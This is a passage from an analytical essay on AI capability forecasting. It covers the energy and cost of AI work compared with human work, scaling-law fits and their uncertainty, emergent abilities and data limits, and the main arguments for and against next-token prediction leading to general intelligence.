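| Brain only | 20 W | 43 seconds | 4.3 hours |
| Whole body | 100 W | 9 seconds | 52 minutes |
| Electricity use per person in the EU | 708 W | 1.2 seconds | 7 minutes |

If the agent needs one run to finish a job that takes a person two hours, it uses more energy than the person's brain but less than the person's whole body. If it needs three runs, it uses more than the body too. For a short written answer, the model usually uses less energy than the brain alone, since few people can read a question and write a good reply in 43 seconds.

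The brain-only comparison can also include training on both sides. The 3.5 megawatt-hours a young brain uses, spread over a career of 80,000 hours, add 44 watt-hours to each hour of work, for a total of 64. If a model's research and training use as much energy as its inference, as the even split at OpenAI suggests, the agent task rises to 172 watt-hours, which equals 2.7 hours of human work instead of 4.3.

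These calculations assume that the person and the model do the job equally well. They also don't show that using the model saves energy, because people still use energy while an agent does their work. Still, energy per finished task is a better measure of efficiency than comparing the wattage of a brain with that of a supercomputer, as Chiel and colleagues do.

### What the bills imply about the cost of AGI

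These figures show what developers pay for their current systems, and much of the money goes to serving customers and running experiments. They are not estimates of what AGI would cost. Spending could keep rising without producing AGI, or someone could find a method that needs far less computation.

Companies might be able to afford a 10-gigawatt training run, which Ostrovsky thinks possible by the end of the decade. At $45,000 per kilowatt, the data centres would cost about $450 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, using it for 90 days costs about $22 billion, and electricity adds $2 billion. The total of about $24 billion is well below Boaz Barak's rough ceiling of $100 billion for training a system. It would be harder to raise the $450 billion first, which is about what the five largest spenders invested in all of 2025.

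The growth in spending can't continue for long, however. If the largest run costs $1.1 billion at the start of 2027 and costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year, they will pass $100 billion in early 2032. If AGI requires much more computation than that sum can buy, developers will depend on cheaper chips and better algorithms. Forecasts of how much training compute AGI requires disagree by many orders of magnitude.

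Running costs are less of a constraint on AGI. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for an 86-watt-hour agent task costs less than a cent. If electricity is about a tenth of the total, the task costs about 9 cents to run. An AGI that used a hundred times as much computation for an hour's work would cost about $9, less than most skilled workers earn in an hour.

Power would then mainly limit how many such systems could work at once. H100s need about 10.4 kilowatts to match one brain at Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. The IEA projects 53 gigawatts for AI-focused data centres in 2030, which could run about five million such systems on H100s, before allowing for cooling. Chips ten times as efficient would raise that to fifty million, still a small fraction of the world's workforce.

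## How much data and computation each improvement takes

To measure how model quality depends on computation, researchers have trained hundreds of small models and fitted formulas, called scaling laws, to their prediction errors. The best-known formula implies that halving the part of the error that training can remove takes 50 to 90 times as much computation.

### The formula and what it implies

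Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The error measures how badly the model predicts the next token on average, in nats. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which would remain even for an ideal model. The second term is the extra error from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra error from training on a limited amount of text. The last two terms together are the reducible error. The fit also supplies the constants A, B, α and β, and the published exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The cost of halving the reducible error follows in three steps:

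1. Halving the size term takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7 times as many parameters.
2. Halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9 times as many tokens.
3. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so it grows 7.7 × 11.9 = 91-fold.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the reducible error of the best model for a given compute budget falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), which is −0.15 here. Halving that error takes a 91-fold increase in compute, and halving it again takes another 91-fold increase, or about 8,300-fold in total.

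The published exponents were slightly wrong because DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, as a lead author of the DeepMind paper later confirmed. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in a DeepMind chart and fitted the formula again. The new exponents reduce the increase in computation needed for a halving to 49-fold.

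Other fits vary more widely. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) used DeepMind's results on a different body of text. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues used a public collection of training runs, Farseer, and another of their own. The last column of the table follows from the exponents.

| Fit | α | β | Compute to halve the reducible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 91× |
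| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 49× |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 51× |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.27 | 0.24 | 230× |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 0.34 | 0.31 | 72× |

DeepMind's Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. According to the 2024 refit, its error was 1.97 nats per token, of which only 0.16 was reducible. Halving the reducible part would take about 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, close to estimates of the training compute for GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3 model, and would lower the total error by just 4%. Those models were much more capable than Chinchilla, so small reductions in error seem to matter a great deal, although better data and post-training also helped.

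The computation needed to halve the reducible error also depends on E, which nobody has observed directly. Videau and colleagues found that the formula wrongly treats size and data as independent, because increasing both together lowers the error more than the formula predicts. Adding one parameter for this interaction made their forecasts 1.5 to 3 times more accurate. Both formulas fit the observed runs closely, but on the team's own runs the new one lowers the estimate of E from 1.75 to 1.14. More of the error then counts as reducible, and halving that part takes about 740 times as much computation instead of 72.

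These requirements are for a fixed training method. Epoch AI's data suggest that better algorithms and larger budgets have together raised effective compute 10.7-fold a year. If that continues, developers will get a 49-fold increase in about 20 months.

### Extrapolating to larger models

OpenAI used scaling laws to accurately predict GPT-4's final error on a collection of the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026).

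The standard formula doesn't always do so well. *Meta Models* (2026) tested it on Delphi, a family of models whose largest member took 333 times as much compute as any run used to fit the formula. The formula's predictions for the larger models were off by 0.149 nats on average, while the Delphi developers' own forecast was off by 0.018. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap grows between the models used to fit it and the model being predicted.

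Extrapolations are uncertain partly because very different curves can fit the same data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) extrapolated from four published sets of training runs to 300 times the largest run. Among curves that fit the data at least as well as the standard method's curve, estimates of the compute needed to reach a given error differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Careless tuning adds to the uncertainty. Lourie and colleagues could see no scaling law in small models when they tried only four combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each size. They needed 256 combinations to get an accurate one.

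This seriously weakens forecasts such as Epoch AI's direct approach, which extrapolates a scaling law to over a million times Chinchilla's training compute.

### Why lower error isn't the same as more ability

Prediction error is an average over all tokens, so it can fall without a model getting better at any particular task. Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so extrapolating from the smaller models can't predict it.

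Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. A score can jump while the underlying skill improves steadily if, for example, an answer counts only when all ten of its tokens are right. A model that gets each token right half the time then succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per token it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time.

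*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports that models scored near zero on a set of reasoning problems until training compute reached 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and then scores rose sharply. But a simple trend fitted to the weaker models predicted the stronger models' accuracy at every step except the last, which in some problems was a simple division. Errors adding up over the steps are a likely explanation for the sharp rise.

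However, the scoring method can't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models assigned to the correct answer, which can rise gradually, and still found that performance improved only once the prediction error fell below a threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks on which scores jump even when partly correct answers earn credit.

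Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation for much of the evidence on both sides. They trained small models hundreds of times to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the random starting point, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The probability of success rose fairly smoothly with size once a model had the minimum capacity for the task. Developers usually train only one large model at each size, so they may see a sudden jump in performance even when the probability of success rises gradually.

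Lourie and colleagues cite a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale. They also cite evidence that models with the same prediction error have about the same abilities if they trained on the same data. Prediction error is therefore useful for comparing models trained on one dataset, but it is a poor guide to when a new skill will appear. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to predict this by giving models part of the solution, so that even small models get some answers right. It fits a formula for how accuracy depends on compute and the amount of help, then uses the formula to predict how accurate larger models will be without help.

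Test scores are not a pure measure of ability either. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that when researchers use standard statistical methods to extract general abilities from many test scores, the result often mostly tracks model size.

### Whether factual knowledge stops improving with size

*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) makes the stronger claim that knowledge barely improves as models grow. Marín tested two families of open models, OPT and Pythia, with 70 million to 30 billion parameters. On multiple-choice mathematics questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, the OPT models' accuracy stayed between 19% and 20%, although their prediction error fell by 31%. Accuracy on arithmetic rose from 2.4% to 31%.

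The experiment can't support the title. The models date from 2022 and 2023, and the largest is small by current standards. The questions covered subjects such as abstract algebra, which test reasoning at least as much as factual knowledge. Random guessing would score 25%, so the models may have failed to handle the multiple-choice format, as Zhao and colleagues found with some small models. The paper is also inconsistent, because in a second experiment two of the same OPT models scored 50% and 44% on MMLU before any changes. Those scores would fit a sample of only 16 questions.

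Hoffmann and colleagues had already reported that Chinchilla averaged 67.5% across all of MMLU, so next-token prediction does not limit models to scores near 20%. Marín acknowledges that the results may not apply to other models.

Larger models do clearly better on direct tests of factual recall. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real. Across 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, accuracy rose with model size and the amount of literature on the topic, which together explained 60% of the variation. *KoSimpleQA* (2025) found that increasing the size of one family of Korean models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters raised the score on a factual test from 3.6 to 32.6.

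*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) covers the widest range of model sizes, testing 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of facts the models recalled rose steadily with each doubling in size. Newer models recalled no more facts than older ones of the same size, even though general capability per parameter doubles every 3.5 months by one estimate Li cites. Li's explanation is that a model can learn a more compact method for reasoning but has to store an arbitrary fact, such as a date. If so, better algorithms reduce the number of parameters needed for skills much more than the number needed for knowledge.

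### How much text children and models need

Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, estimate that children are exposed to fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Large models such as Llama train on about 10 trillion words, according to *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), which is about 100,000 times that number. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, found that children's vocabulary grows faster and faster relative to the amount of language they hear, while language models got constant proportional returns from more text, even when they trained on speech addressed to children.

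In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers tried to train the best model they could on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. More than half of the text was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40% was suitable for children. On the organisers' tests of grammar and language understanding, winning models with a design called LTG-BERT beat Llama 2, which had trained on trillions of words. Most attempts to use a curriculum, such as presenting easier text first, did not help much.

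Current methods can therefore learn a good deal of English from about as many words as a child encounters. But entrants in the BabyLM Challenge could train on the same text many times, so the challenge limited data but not computation. It also did not test for the broad knowledge people expect from a chatbot. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that RoBERTa, an older model trained on much more text, still beat every entry by a wide margin on some of the grammar tests.

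A common reply is that word counts leave out most of what a child learns from. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) points out that people evolved to learn speech and also see, touch and talk back, while a language model gets only text. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* suggests that interaction could account for part of the gap. *Baby Scale* (2026) reports that the kind of language matters as well as the amount, based on models trained on recordings of what individual children heard.

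Evolution could have given humans good learning methods, but the genome is too small to hold the missing information. It holds about 750 megabytes, while 10 trillion words at six bytes each take up 60 terabytes, 80,000 times as much. The senses are a more likely source, but adding other kinds of data has not clearly helped models so far. BabyLM had a category that allowed unlimited images, sound and other non-linguistic data, but its winner's main innovation was to change the order of the training text.

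The comparison is also unfair to models in one respect, because they learn far more facts than any child does. The gap is stronger evidence that models learn language inefficiently than that they learn inefficiently in general.

### When human text runs short

According to the 2024 refit, halving the data term takes 6.7 times as many tokens. Qwen3's smaller models were already trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the next halving would take about 240 trillion. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of public text written by people is roughly 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for quality and repeated use. That is enough for about one more halving. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as using new text, but the benefit of further repetition soon fades.

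Developers can instead train on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. This works best for mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. It is less useful for factual knowledge, since a model can't reliably write facts it never learned.

Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for human text, because the model learns from its own attempts. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning uses computation very inefficiently. A model learns from every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write 10,000 tokens and then find out only whether its answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. At Chinchilla's error rate, 10,000 tokens of ordinary text would provide about 28,000 bits.

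Ord also analysed charts that OpenAI had published for its o1 reasoning model. Letting the model reason 100 times longer improved its mathematics scores about as much as increasing reinforcement learning 10,000-fold would. Developers could make such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training, but not once it took up much of the training budget.

The first argument is probably exaggerated. Much of what a model learns from ordinary text is about wording, while a verdict on an answer is directly about the skill the developer wants. A pretrained model may also only need to learn which of its existing methods to use. The second argument is stronger, but it relies on a single kind of test and assumes that training methods don't improve. Despite the inefficiency, AI systems have so far managed to complete longer and longer tasks, though it isn't clear how much of that progress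 came from reinforcement learning.

### The price of a separate skill

If training on one task doesn't help with others, developers need separate data and computation for each skill. Individual facts take few parameters to store. Models store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, according to research that Li cites, so the founding year of a university, at about 9 bits, takes two to five parameters. Storing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. A model with a search tool can look up many of these facts instead.

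Skills take more computation, but the extra training can still be small compared with pretraining. The midtraining that improved tool use in *MidTool* took about 4.9 × 10^20 FLOP for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, or 0.06% of the computation for its pretraining. At that rate, adding a thousand skills would take 56% as much computation as pretraining. If each skill took a hundred times as much, the total would be 56 times the computation for pretraining.

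This is only one example, and tool use helps in many jobs, so other skills could take much less or much more data and computation. The figure also leaves out the reinforcement learning that followed and the human work of collecting examples and designing tests. For skills that software can't check, that human work may well cost more than the computation.

Larger models may need fewer examples to learn each skill. Zhao and colleagues erased part of two Qwen2.5 models and retrained them on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. They repeated this 80 times for each model. The model with 0.5 billion parameters relearned how to answer in the right format in only some of the runs, while the one with 1.5 billion did so in all of them. But the larger model took three times as much computation per token, so needing fewer examples doesn't necessarily reduce the computation needed to learn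 a skill.

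## Arguments that next-token prediction cannot produce general knowledge

More text and computation only help if next-token prediction can turn them into knowledge that applies to new situations. Several well-known arguments conclude that it can't. Some are about learning only from text, while others are about writing one token at a time, the way training works, or the lack of goals and experience. A system could avoid one of these objections and still be open to another.

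### Learning meaning from text alone

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is so good at statistics that it learns to predict one person's replies to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. Small talk goes well until a bear attacks the other islander, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus could not help, because it doesn't know what the words "bear" and "stick" refer to. Their argument runs:

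1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to something outside language, namely what the speaker intends to communicate.
2. A model trained only on text has access only to the form of language, meaning the words and their order.
3. Form alone does not reveal how words relate to anything outside language.
4. Therefore, a model can't learn meaning from text alone.

The best reply disputes the first premise. Philosophers such as Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom developed inferential accounts of meaning, in which a word's meaning depends largely on its role in reasoning. Someone who knows that bears are heavy, can outrun people and sometimes back off from loud noises knows much of what "bear" means, even if they have never met one. Most people learn "electron" and "Napoleon" this way, and text is full of the inferences they need.

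*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) uses the theories of Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell to examine what a model's internal representations could mean. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. The list also changes with the sentence, so "play" has a different representation in "the children play" and "theatrical play". Frege distinguished an expression's reference, the thing it picks out, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. A model could plausibly learn something like sense from the relations between words. Reference is harder to learn, because a system of words could be consistent without being connected to anything outside it.

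In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) describe text generation as a random walk through a network of tokens with learned transition probabilities. They conclude that a language model tracks patterns in text and not the world, because the same process produces both true and false sentences.

The description is accurate, but it doesn't limit what a model can know, because each probability depends on all the preceding text. Schüle notes that a full table of probabilities for ten-word sequences, with a vocabulary of 100,000, could have 10^50 entries. No model can store such a table, so a model has to calculate the probabilities, and the calculation could involve a representation of the situation the text describes. Experiments on what models learn internally can test whether it does.

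Bender and Koller also gave the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which produced useless answers. Current chatbots give sensible advice, which suggests that the amount and variety of text matter more than the thought experiment implies. This doesn't quite refute the argument, because the octopus had heard only two islanders chatting, while a chatbot has trained on a great deal of text about bears.

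A second reply is that the argument, even if correct, applies only to models trained on text alone. Bender and Koller allowed that a model might learn meaning from text combined with other kinds of data, and developers now train models on images, sound and video. In 2023 Google DeepMind's RT-2 took in camera images and written instructions and produced the movements of a robot arm as a series of tokens. It learned these movements by next-token prediction, so a lack of contact with the world is a limitation of the training data rather than the training task.

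Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that language models receive processed inputs and don't explore the world with a body. They also warn that a model reading a transcript might miss the threat in "say that again and see what happens" because it can't hear the speaker's tone, though a person reading the transcript can't hear it either.

### Errors that multiply with length

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put forward a different argument in a lecture at Harvard. A language model is autoregressive, which means that it adds each token it writes to its input before choosing the next one. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, argued that this dooms such models:

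1. Each token has the same probability, e, of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers.
2. The errors are independent of one another.
3. An answer that has gone wrong can't become correct again.
4. Therefore, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as n grows.

The table applies the formula to an answer of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words.

| Error rate per token (e) | Chance that 1,000 tokens are all correct | Length at which the chance falls to 50% |
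|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 69 tokens |
| 0.1% | 37% | 693 tokens |
| 0.01% | 90% | 6,931 tokens |

Even if LeCun's premises hold, cutting the error rate tenfold allows answers ten times as long. The argument is therefore less damaging than LeCun suggests when he calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The premises are also doubtful. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether real systems behave this way, and suggests that relaxing any of the three assumptions would help. Relaxing only the first would not, because uneven error rates make a fully correct answer less likely if errors remain independent and the average rate stays the same.

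Relaxing the assumption that errors are independent changes the result greatly. Suppose that 1% of tokens are wrong on average, but all the errors fall in a tenth of the answers, on subjects the model knows poorly. The other 90% of answers then have no errors, compared with 0.004% under LeCun's formula. According to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025), LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption.

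The ability to correct mistakes matters even more. Miranda models an answer as either on track or off track, with some chance of switching between the two at each token. If the chance of going wrong is 1% per token and the chance of recovering is 10%, the probability of being on track settles at 10/(10 + 1), or 91%, whether the answer has 1,000 tokens or a million. This applies when the result matters more than each word leading to it, as when a language model notices an error in a calculation and redoes the step. Miranda suggests comparing the two formulas with the performance of real systems, but reports no results.

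An outside checker can also stop errors from accumulating. With an error rate of 1% per token, a model would need about 23,000 attempts on average to produce a correct answer of 1,000 tokens, or 23 million tokens. Suppose instead that a program checks each block of 100 tokens and makes the model rewrite any block that contains an error. The model gets a block right 37% of the time, so each block takes 2.7 attempts on average, and the whole answer takes about 2,700 tokens. This calculation assumes that the model doesn't repeat the same mistake on every attempt. Such checkers exist for mathematical proofs written in the computer language Lean, but few other subjects have one as reliable.

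A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* adds that a long text can differ from everything in the training data and still be coherent and true.

Current systems are a fair test of LeCun's argument, because they still write one token at a time even after reinforcement learning. They often complete software tasks that take a person a day. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens and succeeds half the time, LeCun's formula implies that only seven tokens in a million are fatal errors. Agents probably make mistakes much more often than that but correct most of them, for example by running the program and reading the error message. LeCun's slides also list mathematics, planning and tool use among the things autoregressive models are not good for. Models now use tools routinely, and AI has proved major open conjectures.

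### A shortcut that training can teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, consider LeCun's argument incomplete because it assumes that a model has learned to predict each token fairly well and fails only when it puts many predictions together. They argue that on some tasks training doesn't produce an accurate predictor.

Their example is a path-finding task on a map with several arms spreading from a central point. Suppose there are two arms, 7→3→9→4 and 7→5→1→8. The prompt lists the six links in random order and asks for the path from 7 to 8, which is 7, 5, 1, 8. The easy way to find it is to work backwards from 8, since only 1 leads to 8, only 5 leads to 1 and only 7 leads to 5.

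In ordinary next-token training, known as teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of the correct answer after receiving the correct tokens before it, not its own earlier guesses. The argument is that this undermines learning:

1. Once the model has received "7, 5", it can find the next number by looking up the link that starts at 5, without any planning. The same shortcut works for every later number.
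2. The shortcut is simple, so the model learns it first, and the later numbers then have nothing more to teach it about planning.
3. Only the choice between 3 and 5 still requires the whole path. The model would have to learn the full procedure from this one choice, and a procedure with a single wrong step does no better than guessing.
4. Therefore, teacher forcing can fail to teach tasks that require planning ahead, even with unlimited examples.

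The third premise implies a search that grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, there are 100,000 possible procedures, and the training signal doesn't indicate which ones are nearly right.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models, including a pretrained GPT-2, on 200,000 such maps. The models fitted the training answers perfectly, but on new maps of the same shape they did no better than choosing an arm at random, which gives 50% accuracy with two arms and 20% with five. When given a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

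The results of two changes to the training support this explanation. When the models had to write the path backwards, they learned the task, because each number then followed from the one before. In the second change, the experimenters replaced the correct earlier tokens with meaningless ones, so the model had to predict the whole path from the map. This worked on some of the easier maps, but in most cases the task became too hard for the model to learn.

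This is good evidence that next-token training can miss an easy solution, but not that it always will. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) found that teacher forcing can teach the task in other set-ups, and that part of the difficulty comes from how the map is represented. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) proposes keeping next-token prediction but fixing the problem by rearranging the training text so that information about the goal comes earlier. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but didn't test, that a similar problem affects story-writing, where an author may have to plan a backstory before writing the conflict it later helps to resolve.

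### What a model can learn from intermediate steps

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) seems to prove the opposite. Even a very simple next-token predictor can learn to approximate any function that a computer program can calculate efficiently, given a suitable set of training examples that includes the intermediate steps of the calculation.

A small case shows why the steps matter. The function "exclusive or" takes two inputs, x and y, that are each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A linear predictor, which only adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, can't compute it in one go. It can do so in two steps:

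1. Write a = 1 if x + y is at least 2, and a = 0 otherwise.
2. Answer 1 if x + y − 2a is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

When both inputs are 1, a is 1 and the total in the second step is 0, so the answer is 0. Combining these linear steps gives a nonlinear function. Malach's proof extends this idea to whole programs by breaking them into steps that are each easy to learn. In one experiment, a network with 775 million parameters and no attention (the mechanism most language models use to relate tokens to one another) learned to multiply four-digit numbers from worked examples. It did about as well as a specialised language model with 7 billion parameters.

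The proof also bears on LeCun's error formula. A chain of T steps fails at most ε of the time if each step fails at most ε/T of the time. An error rate of 0.01% per step is therefore enough for a chain of 1,000 steps to work at least 90% of the time. For many simple kinds of predictor, the number of examples required grows roughly in proportion to the length of the chain, not exponentially. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the same rule produces every token, the number of examples need not depend on the chain's length.

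Malach's theorem is compatible with the path-finding failure because the two results concern different training data. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's task, the useful intermediate steps trace the path backwards from the goal, but the training answers don't include them before the first choice. If they did, each step would be easy and Malach's theorem would apply. The models' success at writing the path backwards fits this explanation.

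So next-token prediction is powerful when the training text shows how to reach an answer, and much less reliable when it shows only the answer. Textbooks and program code contain many intermediate steps, but a published proof usually leaves out the failed attempts, and a doctor's notes may give the diagnosis without the reasoning. Malach acknowledges that supplying the steps can be expensive and is often impractical. The theorem shows that suitable training data exists for any such function, but not that anyone has it or could afford to produce it.

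### The claim that learning human behaviour is intractable

The most ambitious argument is that machine learning cannot produce AGI at all. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method. The engineer needs a program of limited size that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would. They argue that even this is intractable, meaning that the time required grows faster than any fixed power of the length of a situation's description, so it becomes astronomical for complex situations.

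The proof, which they call the Ingenia Theorem, works by contradiction. It relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which asks someone to examine examples of inputs and yes-or-no outputs. Either a small, efficient program predicts every output, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to decide which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions. The proof then has four steps:

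1. Suppose that a fast method exists for Dr Ingenia's learning problem.
2. Give it the examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem as though they were data on human behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples. If it does better than chance, a perfect program must exist. If repeated attempts all fail, no such program exists.
4. The fast method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so no such method exists.

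Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future will be at best a "decoy" that seems human-like only until someone tests it carefully.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the flaw in the second step. The method was supposed to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to arbitrary data. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players nearly always make legal moves, and sentences mostly follow grammatical patterns. A method could exploit this structure and still fail on the artificial data in Perfect-vs-Chance. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew, but leaves open whether a fast method can learn human behaviour.

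Guerzhoy adds that if the proof were sound, it would also rule out tasks that computers can already learn. The proof does not depend on the data coming from people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and conclude that learning to classify them is intractable. Neural networks have done this since 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

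Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real problem is at least as hard as the one they analyze, because Dr Ingenia has perfect data and an easy target. But they also require the method to work on any data, which makes their problem harder in another way, so their result doesn't show that the real problem is at least as hard.

A repaired proof would need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn. It would also have to account for inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that make a system better at learning some patterns than others. Image-recognition networks succeeded partly because their design suits natural images. Children presumably benefit from inborn biases too, although that doesn't show that engineers can find equally good ones for AGI.

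One could try to repair the argument by finding parts of human behaviour that are provably hard to learn. People can encrypt messages with pen and paper, and a learner given only the original and encrypted messages might never discover the method. But the task might become easy if the data included the intermediate steps, much as in Malach's theorem. Guerzhoy claims to show only that nobody has proved AGI unlearnable, not that it can be learned. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2026, repeats the claim of intractability without addressing Guerzhoy's objection.

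### Goals, experience and world models

The remaining critics don't claim a mathematical proof. They think that language models lack something that intelligence requires. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the case in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. An intelligent system has goals, and learns from what happens when it acts.
2. A language model learns to predict what people would say, not what will happen, so the consequences of its own actions don't correct it.
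3. It stops learning when training ends, while people and animals learn throughout their lives.
4. Therefore, language models are a dead end, and general intelligence will come from agents that learn continually from experience.

The best reply is that these properties belong to base models, and developers have already changed some of them. A coding agent trained by reinforcement learning has a goal, such as passing a set of tests, and learns from the results of its attempts. The third premise is still largely true, because most systems keep the same parameters between updates.

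Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks perform well on cases similar to their training data and unreliably elsewhere. He recommends combining them with symbolic programs that apply explicit rules. Language models that call a calculator or write and run code are partly hybrids of this kind, so their success supports Marcus's proposal as well as the case for scaling. Their success also counts against the stronger view that language models can't be a useful part of a general system.

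LeCun wants to replace generative models with a system that turns its observations into an abstract description. The system would use a world model to predict how possible actions would change that description, and search for the actions that best achieve its objective within fixed safety limits. It would plan at several levels. A trip from New York to Paris, for example, breaks down into getting to the airport and catching a plane, and then into smaller steps such as hailing a taxi. The world model would learn mostly from video and predict only the important features of what comes next, because the exact details are unpredictable. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded the company AMI Labs to develop such systems.

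LeCun uses a calculation to argue that models need video. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and roughly two million optic nerve fibres each carry about 10 bytes per second, for a total of 1.1 × 10^15 bytes. This is around 50 times the training data of a large language model trained on 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which lowers the ratio to about 15. Raw bytes are also a poor measure of what a child learns, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical. Children born blind acquire language and general knowledge without this visual data.

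LeCun's observation that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours is a better argument, because it compares how efficiently people and machines learn a new skill. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a similar but narrower claim in a November 2025 interview with Patel. He said that current models generalise much worse than people, and compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every standard technique. He thought a second student, who does well after 100 hours of practice, would have the better career. He expected existing methods to keep improving but to stop short of a system that learns as people do, which he thought might take 5 to 20 years to develop.

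In 2023 Sutskever gave one of the best-known defences of next-token prediction. He argued that predicting text very well requires some understanding of whatever produced it. For example, to predict the culprit's name on the last page of a detective novel, a model has to follow the plot. Bachmann and Nagarajan agree that a good enough next-token predictor could reproduce any pattern of text, including the results of planning, but they doubt that training will always find such a predictor.

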